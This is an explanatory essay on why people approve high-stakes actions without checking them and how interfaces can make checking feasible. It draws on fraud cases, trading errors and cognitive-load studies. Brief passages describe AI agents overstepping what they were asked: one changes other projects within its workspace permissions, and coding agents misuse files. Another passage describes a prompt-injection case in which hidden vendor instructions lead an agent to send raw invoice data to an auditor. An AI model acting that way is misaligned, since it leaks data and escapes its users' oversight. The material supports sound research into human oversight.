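# Approving high-stakes actions: why people trust instead of checking, and which interfaces make checking feasible

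## What it means to approve an action you cannot fully check

An approval prompt is a screen that pauses an action until a person allows or refuses it. Many computer systems show one before a consequential step. Customers confirm transfers on a bank's website, doctors sign medication orders in a hospital system, and people browsing the web choose whether to continue to a site whose identity the browser cannot confirm. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, browsers or a command line, also show these prompts before deleting a file or sending a message. The approver takes on responsibility for the result, often without the information or time to check whether the action is right.

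In an ordinary case, a clerk in an accounts department opens a $20,000 payment request from a supplier her company has used for years. The name is right and the invoice number matches a real order, but the bank account number is new, and a note explains that the supplier has changed banks. Thirty more requests are waiting. The clerk can't tell from the screen whether the supplier or a criminal wrote the note, so she risks sending the money to a criminal if she approves the request and delaying money the company owes if she refuses.

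CBS News, drawing on an Inspector General's report, described how a fraudster sent the city of Baltimore a supplier contact form in December 2024. The form used the name of a real employee of a city vendor but gave a personal email address instead of a company one. An accounts payable employee approved the new contact without verifying the person's identity. The fraudster then got staff to change the vendor's bank details and diverted $1.52 million, of which the city recovered $721,236. This type of fraud, in which criminals pose as a supplier or colleague to redirect payments, is called business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts losses from it at $3 billion for 2025.

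### What the approver needs to know

To decide well, the clerk needs to know exactly what will happen when she presses the button, whether her company intends it, and whether anyone can undo it. Her screen shows the sum and the account number, so she knows what the button will do. She can't tell from it whether the account belongs to the supplier her company intends to pay. The screen usually doesn't show whether the transfer can be undone either, although money sent to a criminal's account can be very hard to get back.

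When an AI agent asks for approval, it is often hard to tell from the prompt what the action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 of them pause for a person's approval while the agent works. Most of those prompts show a raw command on a single line, and the sparsest ask for permission with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and counted uninformative prompts among the causes in 31. In one of its examples, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displays a dense script of checks, substitutions and searches. A short command can also be uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs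 whatever code someone has put in that script.

A reviewer may know what a single step does and still not know whether it matches what the user wanted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer can see the violation only by connecting the file to its origin and to the user's original restriction. The paper argues that conventional approval prompts show part of the pending action but omit both that restriction and the steps in between.

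This gap can occur without an attacker. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the practitioner had not requested.

Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harms whose recoverability they could establish were wholly or partly permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These figures come from public reports of things going wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm, but they do show why an approver would want to know about recovery in advance. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup, but a leaked password can't be made secret again. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts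 state whether an action can be rolled back, and how.

Asking users for approval more often does not give them the information they lack. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between a stream of approval requests and automated review. In automated review, a model or rule decides for the user, who can see little of how it decides.

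### Judging by cues and judging by content

The clerk could settle her doubt by verification, which means comparing a proposed action with independent evidence of what someone intended or of what is true. For example, she could ring the supplier on a number from an old contract. The number printed in the request would not be independent evidence, because whoever wrote the request also chose the number. The time and mental effort that one check takes is its verification cost. If each check took ten minutes, checking all thirty requests in her queue would take five hours.

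So she is likely to use a trust heuristic instead, a quick rule for accepting an action based on a cue, such as its source or track record, without checking its content. One example is "We have paid this firm for years." People who use such a rule answer an easy question (do I know this supplier?) in place of a hard one (does this account belong to the supplier?), often without noticing. The rule becomes more tempting as cognitive load rises, meaning that current tasks demand more of a person's limited working memory and attention. Experimenters have tested this effect directly.

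Relying on such cues is generally reasonable. A long honest record is evidence, and an office that verified everything could not pay people on time. Relying on them becomes risky when someone can copy the cue, as the Baltimore fraudster did by using a real employee's name, or when the record comes from different conditions. For example, a hundred ordinary tasks completed without incident are little evidence of what an agent will do when it reads hostile instructions on a web page.

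Psychologists commonly distinguish fast judgement based on cues from slow judgement based on content, a useful but oversimplified division. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 107 practitioners answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Also, 31.8% said they check which file the request names, and 25.2% said they concentrate on the command or title. Someone who checks the file name and approves the rest unchecked is using both kinds of judgement. Speed doesn't reliably show which kind a person is using, since an experienced pharmacist may spot a tenfold overdose at a glance. The survey answers are also volunteers' own accounts of their habits, and probably overstate how carefully they check.

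### Four outcomes and two error rates

Every decision at a prompt ends in one of four ways.

| | The action is legitimate | The action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The person allows it** | right approval | unsafe approval |
| **The person refuses it** | wrongful refusal | right refusal |

A person makes an unsafe approval when they allow an action they should have refused, and a wrongful refusal when they block one they should have allowed. The unsafe approval rate is the fraction of harmful actions that the person approves, and the wrongful refusal rate is the fraction of legitimate actions that the person refuses.

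Suppose the clerk's department receives 100 requests to change a supplier's account, and 5 are fraudulent. If a screen's warning is so alarming that staff refuse everything, they approve no frauds but wrongly refuse all 95 honest requests. If staff approve everything on a bland screen, they let all 5 frauds through, yet 95% of their decisions are correct. Overall accuracy therefore makes careless approval look good when fraud is rare. On a third screen, staff approve 1 of the 5 frauds, an unsafe approval rate of 20%, and refuse 3 of the 95 honest requests, a wrongful refusal rate of about 3%. Staff distinguish fraudulent requests from honest ones only on the third screen, and both rates are needed to show this.

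Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces and had each person judge 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe approvals | Wrongful refusals | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| The same, plus the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
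| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the top row to the bottom, while wrongful refusals crept up. That pattern could mean that reviewers saw more clearly, or merely that they grew more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the two possibilities. Its measure of discrimination is

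d′ = z(share of harmful actions refused) − z(share of legitimate actions refused)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who refuses 60% of everything, whatever it contains, scores zero. The last column applies the formula to the pooled counts for each interface. Discrimination rose, so the reviewers did see more clearly. They also became readier to refuse, turning down 45% of all proposals with the last interface against 27% with the first. With only 20 people per interface the estimates are loose, and the gap in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance.

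People's own confidence cannot replace such measurements. *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020) used signal detection theory to study how 57 students and staff judged fraudulent messages. It found that they were overconfident in their ability to detect fraud, regardless of their technical background.

The balance between the two errors also depends on the base rate, the share of prompts in which the action is harmful. In the experiment it was one half. If the action were harmful in only 10 of every 1,000 prompts and the error rates somehow stayed the same, moving from the first interface to the last would prevent about three unsafe approvals and add about 58 wrongful refusals per 1,000 prompts. That could be worthwhile for large payments but not for routine file edits, depending on how serious each error is and how much effort each check takes.

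### Slips and mistakes

An unsafe approval can be either a slip or a mistake. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defined a slip as the error of doing something one did not intend. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes a mistake as an error of conscious decision, in which the person weighs the options and deliberately picks the wrong one. The clerk makes a slip if she recognises the fraud and means to reject it but hits "approve". She makes a mistake if she presses "approve" on purpose because she believes the account is the supplier's.

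The banking group Citigroup provides an example of each. The slip happened on 2 May 2022. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's financial regulator explained why it fined the firm £27.8 million, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. Two hard blocks, which traders could not override, stopped $248 billion of the order. A "Final Trade Confirmation" then displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at a loss of $48 million.

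The mistake came earlier, on 11 August 2020, when Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and keep some $894 million of principal inside the bank. According to BTW Media, three employees in turn prepared, checked and approved the transaction. All three believed that setting one field would direct the principal to an internal account, but the instructions required setting three fields, and the principal went out to 315 lender accounts. The second and third employees' reviews added little because they shared the first employee's belief. The final warning did not show the total or that principal would leave the bank, so it gave no reason to doubt that belief.

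*Errors*, a design handbook entry from Safari Books Online, recommends confirmations and constraints against slips, and clear feedback and training against mistakes. The London case suggests prioritizing constraints over confirmations. The confirmation failed because the trader did not take in the figure it displayed, which was more than 3,000 times the intended one, whereas the hard blocks worked without anyone reading them. The FCA mainly criticized the desk for having no hard limit on the total value of an order, although the firm's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

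If the clerk with the supplier's request had a few minutes to cancel a payment, she could undo a slip, because she would probably notice it at once. The delay does little about a mistake, because she still believes the payment is right. If asked whether she is sure, she will truthfully say yes, until she learns otherwise from a source outside the request, such as a call to the supplier's old number.

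## When checking is worth the effort

The clerk's call to the supplier would take ten minutes. Whether she should make it depends on how much money the call can be expected to save. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the base rate of harmful actions, d is the chance that the check reveals the harm if there is any, L is the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and c is the verification cost, expressed in money.

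The rule comes from comparing two average costs per request. If the clerk approves every request unchecked, she loses L in a fraction p of cases, for an average cost of pL. If she checks every request, she pays c each time and still loses L when the check misses a harmful request, for an average cost of c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is cheaper when pdL is greater than c. L should exclude any money that is recovered, such as the nearly half that Baltimore got back.

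Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and that the approver's time costs $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute.

| Loss (L) | Chance the check reveals the harm (d) | Value of one check | Time worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.6 | $0.30 | 18 seconds |
| $500,000 | 0.6 | $30 | 30 minutes |
| $5,000 | 0.1 | $0.05 | 3 seconds |

The bottom row describes a weak check, such as rereading a request that a fraudster wrote to look normal. Three seconds is hardly enough to read a line of text, so a person who skips this check loses very little.

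Fraud is more common in some kinds of request than in others, so the value of checking varies too. If 5% of requests to change a supplier's account are fraudulent and a call exposes 90% of the frauds, calling about the $20,000 payment costs $10 and prevents an expected loss of $900. If only 1 in 10,000 of the clerk's ordinary requests is fraudulent, calling about one for the same amount prevents an expected loss of only $1.80. The call breaks even at a fraud rate of about 1 in 1,800. She should therefore call about the new account and approve most of the other thirty requests without calling.

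Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of legitimate actions and each wrongful refusal costs $20, false alarms add about 20 cents to the cost of every check. That would use up two-thirds of the 30 cents in the top row of the table.

### Why people ignore good advice

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that people who reject security advice are usually making a sensible tradeoff. Security specialists have often blamed laziness or ignorance when people ignore warnings. Under Herley's test, advice does more harm than good unless its cost is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to each victim. Δp corresponds to p × d in the formula above.

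Herley's main example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and sites to steal passwords. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year per user. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save even if it stopped every attack. He also estimated direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which would buy less than three minutes of work at the minimum wage.

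Browser warnings about certificates, the digital documents used to verify a site's identity, did even worse. Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm. Nearly all of them came from legitimate sites with expired or misconfigured certificates, while most phishing sites didn't use certificates and so triggered no warning. When p is close to zero, even a large L can't justify much effort.

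These figures are for consumers in 2009 who stood to lose modest sums. By the same arithmetic, a phone call is worth the clerk's time. Herley recommended aiming advice at the people most at risk. He showed that ignoring the advice saved users time overall, but he did not test whether they ignored it for that reason.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the burdens and benefits employees expected for themselves and those they perceived for the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point and then comply less, and they called this limited willingness a compliance budget. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide presentation that summarises the work, the perceived burden matters more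 than the measurable burden, and it builds up from one task to the next.

A budget changes the calculation because each check uses up effort that the employee could have spent on another. If the clerk is willing to spend an hour a day on calls, she can make six, and should choose the six most valuable. She would skip a seventh even if it were worth $15 and cost $10. An employer that demands calls about trivial payments may therefore lose calls about large ones. Seventeen interviews can't show how big the budget is or how quickly it refills, but a larger set points to the same conflict. *Comply or die is dead* analysed the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policies and found that they saw security as getting in the way of productive work.

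### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes the approver knows p, but approvers rarely know it well. Suppose the clerk handles 30 requests a day, or about 7,500 a year. If 1 in 10,000 is fraudulent, she has a 47% chance of receiving no fraudulent requests all year. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 93%. A year without any known fraud is therefore weak evidence about which rate she faces, and she may never hear about a fraud she approved. A low base rate also makes people demand stronger grounds for suspicion before they refuse a request.

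The size of the loss is also easy to misjudge. Herley pointed out that security advice usually describes the worst case. If a fraction p of users are harmed, the worst case is 1/p times the average harm, or about 270 times for phishing at his estimated rate. People who hear only about worst cases may check too much at first and then stop believing the warnings after many uneventful months.

Often the person doing the checking would not bear the loss. Herley noted that American banks absorbed almost all the money stolen from online accounts. Federal rules capped a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering it. With L at $50 instead of $5,000, the check that was worth 18 seconds in the table is worth only about a fifth of a second to the customer. The clerk is in a similar position, since her company would lose the $20,000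 while she has to deal with the backlog. Skipping the call could be rational for her but expensive for her employer. A manager might remove that conflict by giving her time for calls, but a clearer screen would not.

The formula also treats p as fixed, which is wrong when an adversary can respond. Drivers, for example, speed more when the police stop patrolling. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) calls ignoring such responses the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island.

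Game theorists study this situation with the inspection game. If the clerk rang about every request, fraudsters would give up. With no fraud left to find, her calls would be a waste of time and she would stop making them, and then fraud would pay again. Neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. In the stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, each side acts unpredictably and just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour. Fraud then settles at the rate where a check exactly breaks even:

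p = c / (d × L)

For the clerk's ten-minute call, that fraud rate is the 1 in 1,800 calculated earlier. If a better system halved the cost of a call, fraud would fall to 1 in 3,600, and in theory she would check as often as before. Just as oddly, harsher punishment makes people check less often and leaves the amount of fraud unchanged.

People follow this theory only in part. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 98 people decided whether to steal money from one another, while 98 others decided whether to pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment if caught was either 6 or 25 points. In theory, the higher punishment should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the experiment, both fell, and theft responded more strongly. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*,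 Rauhut (2015) raised the incentive to inspect in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also rose, contrary to the theory.

If approvers behave like these inspectors, making checks easier should increase checking and reduce fraud. However, the inspectors learned after every round whether the other player had stolen. Even so, Rauhut found in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) that people learn only slowly in inspection situations. Approvers who get no such feedback will probably learn even more slowly.

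Fixed thresholds are risky because fraudsters can adapt to them. If a company never checks payments under $5,000, a fraudster who finds this out will ask for $4,900. Checking a random share of small payments makes this riskier for the fraudster. But an AI agent that misreads an instruction doesn't time its mistake based on who is checking, so it is reasonable to assume that accidents have a fixed probability p.

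### A test with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people check more when checking takes less effort or is more rewarding. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that those explanations had saved too little effort. For example, if a program estimates the calories in a photo of a meal and lists its estimate for each ingredient, checking the list takes about as much work as estimating the calories oneself.

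The researchers ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Each person saw a maze with four possible exits and an exit suggested by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so a person could find the error by following the route instead of solving the maze. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepted, which is the counterpart of the unsafe approval rate.

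In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance for the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50. It made no clear difference on 10-by-10 mazes, which people could easily solve alone. It may have helped modestly on 25-by-25 mazes, but that result was uncertain. The estimated effect was about half as large as for the largest mazes (0.92 against 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, which does not translate directly into percentages), with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 2.08.

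The form of the explanation mattered too. When written directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the highlighted line, overreliance rose on both medium and hard mazes, to about the same level as with no explanation. The directions contained the same route, but people had to trace it themselves. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate of overreliance could well be above zero.

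Among 114 people working on hard mazes, overreliance was also lower when the stakes were higher, with each correct answer earning 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward in exchange for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People were willing to give up some of their reward to make checking easier, and gave up more when it saved them more work.

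The results fit the model's predictions for c and L. They are weaker evidence about d, because the blue line made errors both quicker to find and harder to miss. The experiments also never varied the base rate. The AI was wrong in one maze out of five, 2,000 times as often as in the 1-in-10,000 example, so people had good reason to keep checking. And the explanations always exposed the AI's errors, because a wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. A fraudster's note about a new bank account and an agent's mistaken description of its own command contain no such visible sign of a problem. Making that text easier to read lowers c but has little effect on d.

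In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searching for information with a chatbot still over-relied on it, even though they had fact-checking tools and 87% used one at least once. Some used the chatbot itself to verify answers, which takes little effort but has a low d. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. Evidence on a screen can itself lead people to trust an answer. *VArify* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI answers about food science, cites earlier work in which even experts over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

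Whether people check may also depend on whether others do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a population whose members were influenced by whether others checked. Making checks easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance, because members were still influenced by others who skipped them. The harm fell when checks were visible to others. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and would need testing in real offices. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbot users check answers as a routine, regardless of how much they trust the system. If so, a habit of ringing about every new account could work better than asking the clerk to decide case by case.

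### What an interface can change

A screen affects c and d most directly. For ordinary payments, the clerk's software could show the account number in the request beside the one the company paid last time. Comparing them might take ten seconds and cost about 17 cents. If that exposed 60% of frauds on $20,000 payments, it would be worth doing even at a fraud rate of 1 in 72,000. For a changed account, the two numbers will differ whether or not the request is genuine, so it would be more useful to show the supplier's phone number from the original contract. The clerk then wouldn't have to search for it and would be less likely to call the number in the request.

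The loss, L, depends mainly on the system behind the interface. Backups, spending limits and a cancellation period for payments all reduce L, and so reduce how much checking is worthwhile beforehand. A prompt can correct a person's estimate of L by stating the total and whether anyone can reverse the action, but it can't make an employee bear a loss that falls on someone else.

The company's software can change p among the requests that reach a person, although no layout changes how many fraudsters write to the company. Suppose a rule automatically approves 90% of the harmless actions and none of the harmful ones. The base rate among the remaining prompts rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and a check that was worth 30 cents becomes worth $3, or three minutes of the approver's time. If the rule also approves harmful actions, the approver can't catch them because they never reach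 the prompt.

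## How mental load leads people to trust instead of check

An approver is usually busy with something else, so she may not even stop to consider whether a check is worth the effort. Suppose the clerk is matching an invoice to an order, with a part number and a total in her head, when a prompt about the supplier's new account appears. To judge it properly, she has to put the invoice aside, remember her company's rules on changed accounts and find the old contract. By the time she returns to the invoice, she may have forgotten both numbers and have to look them up again.

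### From interruption to approval

Working memory holds whatever a person is using, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. When two tasks need it at once, people do worse on at least one of them, even if both are simple. Psychologists call this dual-task interference. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, describe two explanations for it. In the capacity-sharing model, people divide a limited supply of attention between the tasks, so each gets less. In the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done worse. Earlier research had mostly measured how interruptions harm the main task. For approvals, how well people handle the interruption matters more, because the approval request is the interruption.

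The clerk first has to remember that a changed account needs checking. If most of her attention is still on the invoice, she may read the supplier's name and the amount but skip the account number, and then decide based on the familiar name. Approving also lets her return to the invoice at once, while refusing means she has to explain herself or contact the supplier.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken distinguished systematic processing, which is judging by content, from heuristic processing, which is judging by cues. In the later form of her heuristic–systematic model, people stop processing once they are as confident as they want to be. A familiar name can make the clerk that confident in a second. Systematic processing would take her longer, and mental load makes it harder.

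Chaiken tested the distinction in 1980 by giving students a persuasive message that contained either two or six arguments and came from a likeable or an unlikeable person. The number of arguments swayed students who expected to discuss the topic later, because they had a reason to pay attention to the content. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to how likeable the person was.

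Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, apply similar ideas to machines. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behavior that trust guides, but workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own ability also affect it, so a busy person may rely on a system without trusting it much. People can base their trust on what the system has done, how it works or what its designers built it for. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it should be specific to each function. For example, an AI agent's reliable work tidying spreadsheets gives people little reason to trust it with payments.

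Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this account. CybSafe, a company that works on the human side of security, summarises a study of people who had received a real phishing message. They typically read such emails superficially and relied on basic cues, and those who received a lot of email were more likely to be deceived. Urgent wording made people think more, but may have made them less likely to notice signs of fraud. A study of this kind can't show that the volume of email caused the errors, because the researchers didn't vary the load themselves.

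### Experiments that add load

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested Spinoza's idea that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. If rejecting takes a second step, an interruption should prevent it. They showed people true and false statements and interrupted them on some trials. Interruptions made people more likely to take false statements for true ones, but no more likely to take true statements for false ones.

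Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, found that load also changed decisions. People read crime reports in which labels marked some statements as false, and then recommended prison sentences. Digits crawled across the screen as they read, and the busy participants had to watch for every 5. According to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, participants who could ignore the digits recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Busy participants recommended nearly twice as long in the first case as in the second. They had seen the same labels as everyone else, but let statements marked as false influence the sentence. Similarly, the clerk may know that nobody has confirmed the note about the new bank and still count it in the request's favour.

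Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009), in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, point out that most of the evidence for this theory comes from made-up facts, such as statements about an imaginary animal called a glark, which readers can't compare with anything they know. Richter and colleagues argue that people who know a subject can reject false statements about it quickly and with little effort. If so, load should do most harm when the approver can't check a prompt against her own knowledge. The clerk might spot an absurd price even when busy, but she wouldn't know who owns a bank account she has never seen.

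Jenkins and colleagues tested how mental load affects people's responses to permission warnings like those a browser shows before it installs an extension. Twenty-four people learned which permissions were malicious and had to pass a quiz with no errors. They then lay in a brain scanner and responded to 18 warnings in each of three conditions, with about seven seconds for each warning. In one condition, the warning appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory. In another, it appeared after they had picked the code from a list. In the third, they had no code to remember.

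People disregarded 22.9% of the warnings that appeared during the memory task (99 of 432), 8.8% of those that appeared just after it (38 of 432) and 7.4% of those they saw with no memory task (32 of 432). Everyone had just shown that they knew the right answers, so ignorance can't explain the extra errors. The scans suggest that people had trouble recalling what they had learned. The medial temporal lobe, a brain region involved in remembering facts, was less active during the interrupting warnings. People with larger drops in activity tended to make more extra errors. The drop accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people, although 24 people are too few to estimate that share precisely.

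The same researchers then recruited 856 people online to watch a short video, summarise it and copy a confirmation code to another page to get paid. At one of nine moments, a message that looked exactly like one from Google's Chrome browser offered to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | People who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
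| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On switching to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the page | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the confirmation code | 87% |

People ignored the message less often at each of the five quiet moments than at any of the four busy ones. "Ignored" means that they clicked neither "run" nor "dismiss", so these figures measure whether people dealt with the message, not whether they decided well. An approval prompt is harder to ignore because it usually blocks the work until someone answers, so the greater danger is a hasty answer. In the experiment, people who responded at busy moments moved the mouse faster and more directly, which the researchers took as a sign that they were thinking less about the message.

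Mental load can make people worse at noticing an automated system's failures, especially when the system's reliability is constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability was constant.

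Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, asked people to identify phishing emails while holding other information in memory, and found that a heavier memory load reduced accuracy. Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don't mix, new study shows* (2026) reports 977 participants and says accuracy "plummeted". The effect looks smaller in *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a news summary prepared with AI tools, which gives a coefficient of −0.124 (p = 0.049) for the first experiment. If the coefficient is standardised, as the paper's symbol β usually indicates, accuracy fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of extra load. The p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

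In the second experiment, half the participants saw a reminder before checking their inbox, such as "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts" (Parker, 2025, *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*). The reminder improved accuracy and reduced the harm from mental load, although it didn't indicate which emails were fake. This suggests that load had made people forget to look for phishing, and that many could still recognise it when they did look. The reminder helped most with emails that promised a reward, because threatening emails had already put people on their guard.

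Time pressure can also make people defer more to a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 people moved from their own judgement towards an AI's advice on pathology cases, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. The measure counts movement towards both good and bad advice, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

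### Experiments where load did no harm

Load doesn't always make people easier to deceive. In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) asked 26 people to imagine they were temporary office workers organising an event. They had 15 emails to deal with in one 15-minute session and 30 in another. Each session included two phishing emails. With the heavier workload, people spent an average of 11.4 seconds on each email instead of 21.3, a large difference (d = 1.29). But fewer people clicked on a phishing link or attachment in the busy session (8) than in the quiet one (12). That difference could be due to chance, and with so few people the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

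The clicks suggest why the busy session was no worse. Each session had one phishing email that seemed relevant to the event and one that didn't. In the quiet session, 11 people fell for the relevant email and 5 for the other. In the busy session, 8 fell for the relevant one and nobody for the other. Busy people apparently protected themselves by ignoring anything that didn't look like part of the job. Zhuo and colleagues found this pattern only after their main prediction had failed, so it needs a fresh test. Even if it holds, ignoring irrelevant messages would do little to protect people from bad approval prompts, which are usually part of the job, as the clerk's payment requests are.

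In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) played real and cloned voices of newsreaders to 30 people. For some clips, people also did a memory task, comparing each item with the one before. The task didn't generally reduce their accuracy. In a second experiment, people did significantly better when they watched related news footage while listening. The memory task required people to remember only one item at a time, whereas Jenkins and colleagues used seven digits. Listening for an odd voice may also need less working memory than recalling a list of malicious permissions.

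Load can also make people rely less on a machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people followed an algorithm's advice less when it took more mental effort to process. There the load came from the advice itself, so ignoring it was easier, whereas at most approval prompts it is easier to approve. One plausible explanation for both results is that load pushes people towards whichever option takes the least effort. If so, load would cause wrongful refusals in a system that refused payments unless someone actively supported them.

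### The cues people use

A familiar appearance is a common cue for trust, and it is easy to copy. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, asked 22 people to judge whether 20 websites were genuine. The most successful fake imitated Bank of the West, using an address that replaced the "w" in "west" with two v's, and fooled 20 of the 22. Almost a quarter of the participants never looked at the address bar or the browser's other security indicators. All the participants knew that some sites were fake and had no other work to do, so someone in the middle of a payment would probably do no better.

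Forgers can copy security icons to mislead people, and the icons offer little protection if nobody notices when they are missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) had 67 bank customers carry out ordinary online tasks. When the researchers removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, nobody withheld a password. They then removed the picture each customer had chosen earlier to recognise the bank's real site. Of the 25 people who were using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

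People may notice an indicator without being able to use it. Browsers highlight the domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site's owner. In *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, Xiong, Proctor and colleagues found that the highlighting drew people's eyes but gave them no effective protection against phishing. People still have to know which domain the real company uses. Similarly, putting an account number in bold doesn't help the clerk check it if she has no older number to compare it with.

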